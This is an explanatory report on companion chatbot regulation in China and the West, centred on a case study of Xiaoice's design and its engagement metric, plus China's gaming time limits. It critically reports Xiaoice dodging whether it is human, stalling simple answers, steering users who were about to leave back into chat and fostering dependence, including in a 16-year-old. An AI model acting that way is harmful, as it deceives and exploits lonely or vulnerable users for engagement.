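# Companion Chatbot Regulation and Design in China and the West

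## What companion chatbots are and what regulators can act on

A companion chatbot is an AI system designed or used for a continuing emotional or social relationship. Users may treat it as a friend, romantic partner, relative or favourite fictional character. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known American products. Xiaoice, which Microsoft launched in 2014, was for years the best-known Chinese one.

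Laws specific to companion chatbots are very recent. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026), a comparison of Chinese and American rules, describes them as among the first anywhere. China's national rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services (the 2026 Measures), followed on 15 July 2026. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after growing attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His death prompted calls for regulation well beyond the United States and did much to bring about these laws.

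### Companions and general assistants

People use general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for company as well as for answering questions and carrying out tasks. In March 2026 the American non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who used AI, 37 percent had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it and 40 percent had practised conversations or social skills. One child wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend." More children named ChatGPT as the AI tool they used most than named any other, though fewer than half chose it.

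A law therefore can't simply name the companion apps, and legislators have defined the category in different ways. California's SB 243 defines it by what a system can do. According to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the statute covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. New York's definition is based on design. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), an "AI companion" simulates a sustained human relationship by storing past sessions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal affairs. A system must do all of these to qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls California's definition slightly broader,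 since it mentions neither memory nor unprompted questions. The Chinese rules, as summarised in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), apply to services that simulate a person's character, ways of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction.

All of these laws exempt customer-service bots and work tools, but the wording of the exemptions matters a great deal for a general assistant that stores past chats. California exempts a bot that people use *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so the law plausibly covers ChatGPT. New York exempts any system whose maker "primarily" designs and markets it for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so ChatGPT is plausibly exempt there. China exempts question-answering services and work assistants as long as they offer no ongoing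 emotional interaction. A provider that adds ongoing emotional interaction to an existing app has to go through the same assessment as a new companion service. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, think the Chinese definition still needs work and would add a list of covered services to it.

### How the bond forms, and what it earns

An attachment feature is any design choice that builds or keeps an emotional bond. Four elements usually work together, in a rough order.

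The company or the user first gives the chatbot a persona, which consists of a name, a personality and a manner of speaking. Xin notes that developers have mostly pursued human-like personality over human-like appearance, because lifelike avatars still tend to feel wrong even when they look right. Xin uses a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues to explain why a text persona is enough for users to see a mind in a chatbot. Under this theory, people see a mind in a non-human thing when their knowledge of other people seems to fit it, when they want to understand and predict it, and when they want company. A chatbot that talks like a person easily meets the first condition, and a lonely user meets the last.

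Memory then turns a series of conversations into something like a relationship. The system stores what the user told it and brings it up later, for example by asking on Tuesday, in the same voice as before, how Monday's exam went. Its replies are warm because language models learn patterns of affection from huge amounts of human writing, and developers then train them to give answers that people rate highly. One side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and validate them when a friend might object.

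Finally, the user starts to confide. Each disclosure gives the system more material, so its next reply fits better and the user has more reason to confide again. Xin thinks this loop can end in a closed emotional world where users drop all defences and nobody in real life corrects their view of things.

Survey evidence suggests that companion chatbots don't displace friends for most teenagers. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 80 percent of those who had used AI companions spent more time with friends than with the chatbot, while 6 percent spent less. Two thirds of all the teenagers surveyed rated the conversations as less satisfying than those with real friends. But a third of users had at some point taken something important or serious to a chatbot instead of a person. Research on Replika users that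 Xin reviews finds that people are more likely to become attached after a bad life event, when in psychological distress or when they lack human company. Regulators are mainly concerned with this smaller group and with emotional dependence, meaning reliance that harms the user or displaces relationships with people. It is unclear whether chatbots cause loneliness or attract lonely people. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33 percent of those who used it less than once a month or never, but the organisation says that one survey can't settle which way the effect runs.

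The bond is also the company's product. Many apps charge a monthly subscription, and some reserve more intimate features, such as romantic role-play, voice calls or pictures, for paying users. Companies also benefit when users spend more time in the app, because those users have more chances to buy and are less likely to cancel. Xiaoice's developers designed it to increase conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges in one conversation. When a user says goodbye, some apps send a message pleading with them not to leave.

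Companies can also use the conversations as training data. Character.AI's June 2025 terms, as quoted by Robb and Mann, gave the company a "perpetual, irrevocable license" to store, modify and commercialise whatever users wrote. About a quarter of the teenage users in Robb and Mann's survey had shared personal or private information with a companion.

Dedicated companion apps are still a small market. The analytics firm Appfigures counted 337 active, revenue-earning companion apps worldwide in July 2025, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Xin. Consumers had spent $221 million on them by then. That total excludes spending by people who pay for a general assistant and use it for company.

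### Where a rule can act

Regulators can intervene at eight points. The examples come from the New York, California and Chinese rules.

- Content rules forbid certain output. The 2026 Measures ban anything that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm. California requires reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.
- A rule on design goals reaches further back, to what the company was trying to achieve. Chinese providers may not design a service to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction.
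- Disclosure mostly takes the form of an AI reminder, a notice that the chatbot is not a person. New York's provision, which Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026) reproduces, requires one at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while it continues.
- Time rules begin with the break reminder, a notice after a set period of continuous use: two hours in China, three for minors in California. A stricter version is the minor mode, a restricted form of a device, app or service for under-18s with time limits and parental controls.
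- Age rules keep some features from some users. China bans virtual intimate relationships for everyone under 18, which means a chatbot acting as a relative, romantic partner or similar. Such a ban needs age assurance, any method of establishing how old a user is, from a typed birthday to an identity document.
- Crisis response concerns what happens when a user talks of suicide. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1701* (2026) sets out a ban on offering an AI companion that has no protocol for detecting and addressing such statements. In China the provider must also contact a guardian or emergency contact when a life is at risk.
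- Data rules limit what the company may do with the conversations. A Chinese provider needs separate consent before it trains a model on sensitive personal information from chats, and must let users copy and delete their history. Neither American statute has a comparable clause; Xin explains that both states leave the matter to general privacy law.
- Liability comes after the harm. California gives injured people a private right of action, that is, the right to sue the company themselves, for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

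These rules are not equally easy to enforce. Anyone can check an AI reminder by opening the app and waiting. An official can prove a forbidden design goal only with internal documents, or at least the measures the company used to judge its product. Age rules depend on what the company knows about its users, and their wording can defeat their purpose. California's duties towards minors apply to a user "the operator knows is a minor", which gives a company little reason to find out users' ages. Robb and Mann found that companion apps nominally for adults relied on users to state their own age, a method they judged ineffective.

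### Legal routes and regulators

Under prior administrative approval, a company must satisfy the authorities before the public can use its product. Data protection law lets an authority restrict or fine a service for how it handles personal information. Consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, including false claims about what a chatbot is or can do. Product liability law lets an injured person, or the family of someone who has died, sue the maker over a defective design or a missing warning. A statute on specific features directly requires companies to include them or leave them out.

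China relies on the first of these and combines it with detailed rules on features. Its main internet and AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the 2026 Measures together with the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of industry and public security, and the market regulator. Formally, the Measures require a filing before launch, not a licence. The provider must assess the service's safety and submit the report to its provincial internet regulator, then do so again on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. App stores must verify the assessment before they list the app, so in practice the filing works much like a licence. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a trivial sum for a large company. An order to suspend new registrations or shut the service down is a more serious threat.

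In the United States, authority is split among the federal government, the states and the courts. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. States write their own statutes and enforce them differently. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties, while California relies on lawsuits by injured users. Product liability claims go through the courts without involving a regulator.

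A companion app in the European Union can come under several authorities at once because the EU divides enforcement by subject. National data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The European Commission and national authorities share enforcement of the AI Act, and national consumer authorities enforce consumer law.

### How many people use them

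Robb and Mann's survey of April and May 2025 found that 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. Fifty-two percent used one at least a few times a month, and 13 percent used one daily. American legislators and journalists repeat the 72 percent figure most.

The number depends heavily on the definition the teenagers saw. It described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" and named Character.AI and Replika. It also counted ChatGPT or Claude when someone used them as companions, but excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions. In later comments to Education Week (2025), Robb wondered whether some respondents had confused companions with general chatbots, which would inflate the number. He still thought it likely that many children were using companions.

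Far fewer teenagers report using chatbots for companionship when surveys ask about specific uses. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers, conducted in autumn 2025, that covered chatbots of every kind. Sixty-four percent used them, 16 percent had used them for casual conversation, and 12 percent had used them for emotional support or advice. In Robb and Mann's survey, 12 percent of all teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support, 9 percent as a friend and 8 percent for romantic or flirtatious interactions, while 46 percent regarded them as a tool or program. The surveys give different figures for how many teenagers have used a "companion", but both put the share seeking emotional support at 12 percent. That share is the better guide for a regulator worried about attachment.

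Adults report less of this. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10 percent of American adults reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4 percent for companionship. The first figure is twice as high among adults under 30, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

The nearest Chinese counterpart is a China Youth and Children Research Center survey of more than 8,500 primary and secondary school students in seven regions, conducted between June and August 2025. More than 60 percent had used AI (Zou, 2026, *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds*). This figure covers any kind of AI, so it should be compared with the 86 percent of American children in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey rather than the 72 percent for companions.

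Probably more than a fifth of the Chinese students used AI to chat or share their feelings. Zou gives the figure as over 35 percent of all respondents, but the percentages probably refer to AI users only. The same list has 71 percent using AI for homework, which is more than the share who had used AI at all.

In the same survey, 46.4 percent of respondents said they would rather talk to AI than to real people when upset, and Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) adds that more than 20 percent "only wanted to chat with AI". Among American children, 5 percent told Common Sense Media that they would take their feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first. These figures don't establish a difference between the two countries, because the questions differed. The American children chose from a list that included a trusted adult and a friend, and a student who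 would rather talk to AI than to "real people" when upset might still have picked a friend from that list.

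## Xiaoice: a Chinese companion designed for long conversations

Li Di, then at Microsoft's search technology centre in Asia, started work on Xiaoice at the end of 2013. Microsoft launched it on 29 May 2014, and within 72 hours users had added it to 1.5 million group chats. It was free, and people in China could talk to it inside apps they already had, such as WeChat, QQ and Weibo. The developers later published an explanation of how it worked and the metric they were trying to raise.

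Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, say Xiaoice's main goal is to be "an AI companion with which users form long-term, emotional connections". They illustrate this with one man's chats. In the first session he tried out its functions. Within two weeks he was discussing a Japanese manga with it, and after four he asked it what kind of boys girls like. After seven weeks he talked to it almost every day. By the 71st session, two weeks later, it was his first choice whenever he needed someone to talk to. The developers present this as a success and don't report whether he talked to other people less.

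In the first of those sessions, the man asked whether Xiaoice was human. It replied, "you'll know it after chatting with me more". When he asked again whether it was a chatbot, it answered "So what?" and promised not to be indifferent to him. Yet later in the same paper, the developers write that they should never confuse users on this point.

### The persona

In China, Xiaoice had the persona of an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018), an earlier paper from the same team, gives her age as 19. The developers chose the persona by collecting the conversations of millions of people and labelling each person as having a "desired" persona or not. Swearing, bullying and inappropriate requests counted against them. Most of the people with the desired persona were young women, so the team made Xiaoice a young woman.

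This procedure can identify polite people, but it can't show that users wanted a teenage girl for company, and the designers chose her exact age. According to *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men*, a Sixth Tone feature from late 2020, Li said that 75 percent of Chinese users were men and that most users came from small towns and villages.

### How the system chose a reply

A message first went through what the developers call the empathetic computing module, which rewrote it so that it made sense on its own. If the user was talking about the singer Ashin and wrote "I don't like him", the module replaced "him" with the name. Classifiers then labelled the topic and the user's intention, mood and opinion. The system added stored details about the user, including age, gender, interests, occupation and personality. Together these formed the "query empathy vector". A second set of labels,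 the "response empathy vector", described the reply Xiaoice should give: whether to stay on the topic, what mood to convey, and how to stay in character.

When the team tested this module on Weibo users, CPS did not change significantly, but the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Zhou and colleagues give no figure for growth without the module, so it is hard to know how much of the rise the module caused.

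The dialogue manager then selected which part of the system would answer. It sent ordinary text to Core Chat, which handled open-ended conversation, and pictures to a module that commented on them. Certain words or moods activated one of about 230 skills, such as weather reports and bedtime sheep-counting.

The Topic Manager, part of the dialogue manager, looked for signs that a conversation was dying, such as the user replying "OK", "I see" or "go on", or Xiaoice merely repeating the user's words. It then picked a new subject that was related to the chat, fresh, popular and likely to interest the user. In one example, a user had said that he was bored and going to bed. Xiaoice told him to go ahead, but the chat continued, and Xiaoice brought up a song he didn't know and offered to send it. According to Zhou and colleagues, the system had detected that he was about to end the conversation.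 In a month-long test, the Topic Manager raised Core Chat's CPS by 0.5.

Core Chat worked more like a search engine than like today's language models. It searched for suitable replies in a database of past conversations, which held more than 30 billion message-and-reply pairs by May 2018, and in a collection of sentences from lectures and news articles. A small neural network generated additional candidates. By May 2018, 70 percent of Xiaoice's replies came from its own earlier chats, so users' messages helped supply its replies to other people.

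A ranking model chose among the candidate replies, and its training data directly reflected the aim of long conversations. Human labellers gave a reply 0 if it was likely to end the conversation, 1 if it would help to keep it going, and 2 if it was empathetic, in character and likely to "drive the conversation". For a user with a stomach ache, the advice that exercise is good for you earned a 0, asking whether the user had been drinking hot water earned a 1, and "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" earned a 2. For comments on pictures, the team computed the ratings from how often users had continued the conversation afterwards, instead of using labellers.

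Xiaoice's skill "Comforting me for 33 days" started when the empathetic computing module detected that a user was in an extremely negative mood. It used the Core Chat engine with a database of replies specific to the skill. It had run in more than 50 million sessions by the time Zhou and colleagues described it. They class it as a "deep engagement" skill, meant to improve long-term engagement by meeting particular emotional or intellectual needs. They don't report whether users felt better afterwards.

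### Conversation length as the reward

The developers modeled a chat as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe repeated choices. At each turn $t$, the system observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The developers assumed that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the next step. Xiaoice's state consisted of the rewritten message, the conversation so far and the two empathy vectors. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state, so $a_t = \pi(s_t)$.

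The process is hierarchical because the system chooses at two levels. A top-level policy picks a skill, and that skill's own policy picks each reply until the skill finishes. In the chat about Ashin, the top-level policy switched from casual conversation to music, then to playing a song, then to concert tickets.

The reward comes from the user's responses, and the aim is to find the policies and skills with the highest expected CPS. The simplest reward that fits this aim is one point per exchange. A session of $T$ exchanges then earns $T$ points, and the best policy is

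$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[T].$$

The team estimated this expected value by averaging the length of real sessions from millions of users, typically over one to six months. In the model, the process ends with the conversation, so a reply gets no credit for bringing the user back the next week. The estimate includes such later effects only because the team measured sessions over months.

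A hypothetical user opens Xiaoice ten times a month, twice to ask about the weather and eight times to chat, with the chats averaging 20 exchanges. If Xiaoice answers each weather question in 2 exchanges, its CPS for the month, the average number of exchanges per session, is (2 × 2 + 8 × 20) / 10 = 16.4. If it stalls and takes 8 exchanges to answer each weather question, CPS is 17.6, so stalling looks better at first.

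Suppose, though, that prompt answers make the user trust the chatbot, so later chats run to 25 exchanges, while stalling annoys the user and cuts later chats to 15. From the second month on, CPS is 20.4 with prompt answers and 13.6 with stalling. Over six months, the averages are 19.7 and 14.3.

| Policy | Month 1 | Each later month | Six-month average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer at once | 16.4 | 20.4 | 19.7 |
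| Stall | 17.6 | 13.6 | 14.3 |

The gain depends on the chats becoming longer. If quick answers only led the user to ask about the weather four times a month instead of two, CPS would fall to 14, even though the user was opening the chatbot more often. CPS alone would not measure all of the benefit of a useful skill. The team also tracked the number of active users, which would include people who stayed because Xiaoice was useful.

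Zhou and colleagues argue that measuring over months prevents many ways of gaming the metric. A chatbot that keeps saying it doesn't understand can prolong one conversation, but few people will want another. Even so, the team was willing to let Xiaoice delay a simple answer. In an example from Shum and colleagues, a user asks what time it is, and Xiaoice says something else to draw the user out before eventually giving the time and asking about travel plans.

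Measuring over a long period lowers the score of a chatbot that irritates people, but not of one that makes them dependent, because dependent users come back and talk at length. The formula doesn't distinguish them from users who simply enjoy the conversation.

No algorithm solved the equation. The top-level policy was a set of triggers, some learned from data and others simple keyword rules, and the developers wrote most of the skills' policies by hand. They then ran A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and others keep the old one, and commonly compared CPS and the number of active users. CPS therefore shaped Xiaoice mainly through what its engineers chose to build and keep. Zhou and colleagues concede that the benefit of a single unified framework "remains to be proved".

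### What the numbers measure

Zhou and colleagues give the following figures for each generation.

| Generation | Launch | CPS | Active users | Main additions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million | Text chat with retrieved replies |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million | Several platforms; answers from Bing |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million | Images and voice |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million | Real-time vision; music and film chat |
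| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million | Two-way voice; neural reply generator |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million | Empathy models; smart-device control |

CPS rose mostly between 2014 and 2015 and had stopped rising by 2016. The developers consider the plateau an achievement because they were adding skills, such as control of household devices, that people use in very short sessions. They credit the empathy models with keeping CPS at 23.

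For comparison, Zhou and colleagues give 1 to 3 for digital assistants, 14.6 for the latest social chatbots on Amazon's Alexa, and 9 for conversations between people. The last figure comes from their own user study, which the paper doesn't describe, and they don't explain what ends a session. Two friends who exchange a few messages at breakfast and a few more at lunch could be counted as having one long conversation or two short ones. The claim that people talked longer to Xiaoice than to each other is therefore weak.

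The count of 660 million "active users" also needs care, because the developers use the term to mean subscribed users. The figure is probably closer to the number of accounts that had ever signed up than to the number of people chatting in a given month. In January 2018, Shum and colleagues reported more than 100 million unique users worldwide, far below the 500 million in the table for the generation launched the previous August. Chen (2021), reporting for the news agency AFP, gave 150 million users in China. Xiaoice had a very large number of users by any of these counts, but the figures come from the company and don't measure the same thing.

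### The 30-minute timeout

Xiaoice's longest text conversation in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 exchanges, about one every 15 seconds. Its sister products, Zo in the United States and Rinna in Japan, had longest conversations of almost 24 hours and just over 17 hours. The longest voice conversation lasted a little over six hours. The developers checked with these users that their messages had not come from another bot. Shum and colleagues cite the high number of conversation turns per session (CPS) and the long sessions as evidence of Xiaoice's value to users in their daily lives.

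No companion law required a time limit, but Zhou and colleagues write that, for the sake of users' health, Xiaoice's developer set "a 30-minute timeout for each conversation session", which forced people to take short breaks.

It is unclear whether the timeout applied to both of Xiaoice's modes, text chat and "full-duplex" voice. In text chat, the user and the chatbot took turns. In full-duplex voice, both could speak and listen at once, as on a telephone; Microsoft's *Much more than a chatbot* compares the older, half-duplex method to a walkie-talkie. The phrase "each conversation session" suggests that the limit applied to both modes, but it comes straight after the example of the six-hour voice conversation, and the developers never state that the limit applied to text.

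The limit is also hard to reconcile with the records, because a six-hour session would have been impossible if sessions ended after 30 minutes. Either the company introduced the limit after the record conversations, or the company counted a conversation as one session despite the breaks. The 29-hour chat, at least, took place before 2018, since Shum and colleagues list it.

In their discussion of ethics, Zhou and colleagues write that the system "may force the user to take a break" if it detects that someone has been talking long enough that it may damage their health. If a user starts a long chat at two in the morning, Xiaoice can suggest going to bed and continuing the next day. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a personality more perfect than any real person's could give users unrealistic expectations and lead to addiction.

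A 30-minute limit would have had little effect on the company's main measure. Shum and colleagues reproduce a 31-minute late-night chat of 34 exchanges. At that pace, an average session of 23 exchanges takes about 21 minutes, so the average user would rarely have reached the limit. It would mainly have affected the heaviest users, who could return after a break of unspecified length. On paper, the limit was still stricter than the break reminders China and California now require, which don't force anyone to stop.

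### Filters, removals and user protection

Xiaoice's developers were filtering political subjects by 2016. That November, CNNMoney and China Digital Times reported that the chatbot evaded questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and a mocking nickname for Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Microsoft then confirmed some filtering to Fortune (2016). The chatbot had replied "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab" to a message containing the words "topple the Communist Party".

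The filter failed to prevent a more damaging episode. In early August 2017, Tencent, which owns QQ and WeChat, took Xiaoice off QQ after the chatbot had said that its "China dream is to go to America", according to a Financial Times report cited by Darrow (2017) in *Uh Oh*. Liu explains in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* that the "China Dream" was Xi's slogan for strengthening the nation. Tencent also removed Turing Robot's chatbot, BabyQ, which had said that it didn't love the Communist Party. In a statement included in Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party*, Tencent said that outside companies supplied the chatbots and that the service would resume "after improvements". Xiaoice later returned to QQ.

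Xiaoice was also removed for reasons other than politics. WeChat had already halted it three days after its launch in 2014, citing data privacy, according to The World of Chinese (2021). WeChat dropped it again in 2019, a decision Li declined to discuss with Sixth Tone. Sixth Tone links the company's setbacks to both sexual and political content. One user, for instance, had complained that Xiaoice kept sending pictures of scantily dressed women.

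Li told the podcast Story FM that the developers responded by building "an enormous filter system", which kept Xiaoice away from certain subjects, above all sex and politics, and made it "dumber". Many long-term fans felt that the company had damaged their relationships with the chatbot. One user gave Sixth Tone a long list of complaints that he had collected from members of a fan group on QQ. One member complained that the company had used them "as tools to make her smart" and begged Li not to take her away. Replika's users reacted in much the same way to changes in 2023.

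Besides censorship, the filter system monitored users' moods, especially for signs of depression and suicidal thoughts. Li said Xiaoice would send supportive messages for several days after a break-up. He said no humans were involved and nobody inside or outside the company could read the records. That protected privacy, but it also meant that no employee would see that a particular user was in danger.

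One man told Sixth Tone that he messaged Xiaoice when he was 22 and about to kill himself. Xiaoice replied five minutes later, promising that it would always be there, and he went back to bed. He believes that the chatbot saved his life. The reply he quoted did not include a crisis line. His case suggests that attachment to a chatbot can help someone in an emergency, but one survivor's account is not enough to establish how often Xiaoice helped or failed people in his position.

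Censorship limited the subjects Xiaoice would discuss and, for a time, the apps where people could find it. Measures to protect users added breaks and monitoring for distress. A filter on sexual content could serve either purpose, since it can protect minors and satisfy media regulators, but Sixth Tone describes sexual content in connection with regulators' objections. Neither kind of change removed Xiaoice's affectionate persona or the effort to keep people talking.

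They also didn't keep minors away. Liu Taolei, who has brittle bone disease, began messaging Xiaoice when he was 16 and talked to it night after night. He called it his first love. Once, when he hadn't messaged as usual, it wrote to him first: "Please message me when you’re free. I’m very worried." The 2026 Measures prohibit Chinese providers from offering a virtual romantic partner to anyone of that age.

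### After Microsoft

Microsoft spun Xiaoice off as an independent company in July 2020. A month later, the company let users create virtual partners and choose their names, genders, looks and personalities. Chen reports that by August 2021, people could build a virtual girlfriend or boyfriend on WeChat and exchange texts, voice messages and photos with it. So the company had expanded its attachment features while filtering sex and politics. China's 2026 rules address these features by barring providers from inducing emotional dependence, according to 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026).

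Li told Sixth Tone that he saw the virtual partners as a "rebound", a support for people who were still looking for a human partner. Chen Jing, a digital humanities scholar at Nanjing University, feared that the chatbots could hook vulnerable people and leave them open to exploitation. Many users didn't think of Xiaoice as temporary.

Users didn't pay for their bond with Xiaoice, but their conversations improved the technology, which the company sold to other businesses for virtual assistants, financial analysis and content production. By late 2020 these sales had brought in more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million). Rinna could make money more directly by sending users grocery coupons when it detected a need during a chat. Zhou and colleagues report that far more people acted on these than on ordinary coupon or advertising campaigns.

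Large language models then overtook the technology that had made Xiaoice distinctive. In *李笛独家对话* (Zhao, 2026), an interview for the Chinese outlet Phoenix Tech, Li gives his explanation of why the company fell behind. He says that in 2023 Harry Shum, a co-author of both Xiaoice papers and by then the company's de facto controlling shareholder, stopped the team from training large models in China. The company had 100 million yuan in cash at the time. Li's group trained models in Japan with computing power borrowed from Microsoft, but couldn't get the same work approved in China.

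Li left in 2024 after a fight for control. He says the company removed him while he was investigating corruption. The interview gives only his side, so it isn't enough to establish why he lost his post or whether Shum's decision was a mistake. In Zhao's account, Xiaoice missed the best years for large models and was left trying to keep its position in "digital employees" and virtual humans, which have more to do with corporate customers than with lonely users.

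In September 2026 Li's new company, Nextie, began a closed test of a product in which several AI agents work together. He wants people to form emotional ties with these agents too, but he no longer treats companionship as a product in itself. He told Zhao that a virtual boyfriend built only for chatting is too small an aim. He also rejects daily user numbers as a measure of success and would instead compare revenue with the cost of computing, a measure by which a 29-hour conversation with a user who pays nothing loses money.

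## China's time limits and minor mode before the companion rules

Xiaoice's developers chose its 30-minute timeout, but the Chinese government set the limits for online games, which by 2021 were among the strictest in the world. Regulators later extended the same approach to phones and other apps through minor mode, and in 2026 to companion chatbots. Researchers have had several years to study the gaming limits but only months to study the companion rules.

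### Permitted hours and identity checks

Other Asian governments had already tried to keep children away from games at night. *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists shutdown systems in Thailand, Vietnam and South Korea. The South Korean law barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 am from 2011 until 2021, when the government abolished it as outdated and basically ineffective. China's press regulator, the National Press and Publication Administration, had been developing anti-addiction systems and real-name checks since 2005.

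China's first nationwide cap on minors' online gaming hours took effect on 1 November 2019. Companies could offer under-18s no more than 90 minutes of play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and none between 10 pm and 8 am. A second cap took effect on 1 September 2021. It allowed play only from 8 to 9 pm on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and official holidays, according to Xinhua's *China tightens measures to prevent online gaming addiction among minors* (2021). In a week without a public holiday, this cut a minor's legal maximum from ten and a half hours to three.

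*Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, Wang's unpublished paper on the Chinese app market, explains how companies enforce this. Players register with an official identity document, which the company checks through a system connected to a national database. If the document belongs to a minor, the game logs the player out when the hour ends and blocks logins until the next permitted hour. Guest accounts give only limited access, so a child can't simply skip registration. Companies that don't comply risk fines and the suspension of their licences, a serious threat in a country where every game needs official approval.

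The check shows whose document the player used, but the player may be someone else. A child can log in as a parent, use a VPN (a service that disguises the user's location) or switch an iPhone's app store to Hong Kong. Some companies therefore added facial recognition at login and during play. Offline games are exempt.

### Seven billion hours of play

The largest study of the 2019 limits found no sign that they worked. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, obtained playing records from Unity, which makes software for building games. The records covered the 11 weeks on either side of 1 November 2019 and ended before the pandemic could distort them. They contained 7 billion hours of play in China, more than a million games and 2.4 billion player profiles, with a separate profile for each game a person played.

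Before downloading the data, the team defined heavy play as at least four hours a day, at least six days a week. They also decided that a change would matter in practice only if the odds of heavy play differed by a factor of two.

Heavy play rose slightly, from 0.77 percent of profiles in an average week to 0.88 percent. The odds of heavy play rose by a factor of 1.14, far below the team's threshold, and they rose more in Russia, Poland and Sweden over the same weeks. Average playing time also rose, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. The team separately followed 10,000 profiles that were active in all 22 weeks, including any that seemed to move abroad after the limits began, as a VPN user's would. Those players didn't cut back on heavy play either. The number of new accounts didn't rise, though it might have if children had re-registered under other names.

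Zendle and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. But Unity's records don't include ages, and most players are adults. Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4 percent of the time people in China spent on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of Unity's heavy players and all of them had stopped, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77 to about 0.72 percent. That drop would have been far below the team's threshold for a meaningful change, and a small increase among adults would have hidden it. On that assumption, the study would have found no meaningful change even if the policy had worked perfectly. Minors would have had to make up about half of all heavy players for their absence to meet the threshold.

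Unity's records are also thought to cover mainly games by small developers. Tencent and other large companies say they enforce the limits, but the authorities can't easily police tens of thousands of small studios. If children moved from the large companies' games to the small studios' games, play could have fallen overall while rising in Unity's records. Zendle and colleagues raise this possibility but advise caution about it.

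The team repeated the analysis around 1 September 2021, when much stricter limits took effect, and found that heavy play rose from 0.44 to 0.59 percent of profiles. Reviewers had suggested this check, which was not in the team's preregistered plan. The result makes it unlikely that the new limits greatly reduced heavy play across this part of the market, but because the data again mixed adults with minors, it can't show whether children played less.

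### Studies of the 2021 limits

*Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) uses age data from a national household survey to compare minors with young adults, who faced no limits, before and after the 2021 restrictions. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a popular new game, should cancel out. Minors' gaming and internet use fell sharply relative to the adults', which Wang describes as "substantial but incomplete compliance".

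In Wang's earlier working paper on high school students aged 16 to 19, 58 percent played games before the 2021 limits. Afterwards, the share fell by 10 to 11 percentage points more among minors than among adults. Minors' total internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day, or roughly a fifth.

The gaming limits probably don't explain all of those 56 minutes. Wang estimates that a typical high school student who followed the new rules exactly would have played 48 minutes less a day, and many students evidently didn't. Perhaps some minors who gave up a game also stopped chatting about it online or watching other people play, but other changes may have contributed too.

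Other studies found smaller effects or had no comparison group. Li, Valerino-Perea and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of the world’s first regulatory, multi-setting intervention on sedentary behaviour*, analysed surveys of 7,054 pupils in Guangxi province, who answered in autumn 2020 and again a year later. Time on phones, tablets and handheld consoles, the closest available measure of online gaming, did not change significantly. Total screen time fell by about ten minutes a day, mainly among secondary school pupils. However, the government also restricted homework and private tutoring that summer. Pupils may have spent some of the extra free time on screens, which would hide part of the effect of the gaming limits.

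Yang and colleagues followed 459 rural adolescents for a year. Average time spent on phone games fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours a week among those who scored as addicted to their phones, and from 2.7 to 2.4 among the others. But the first questionnaire went out in September 2021, when the limits already applied, and the study had no comparison group of adults.

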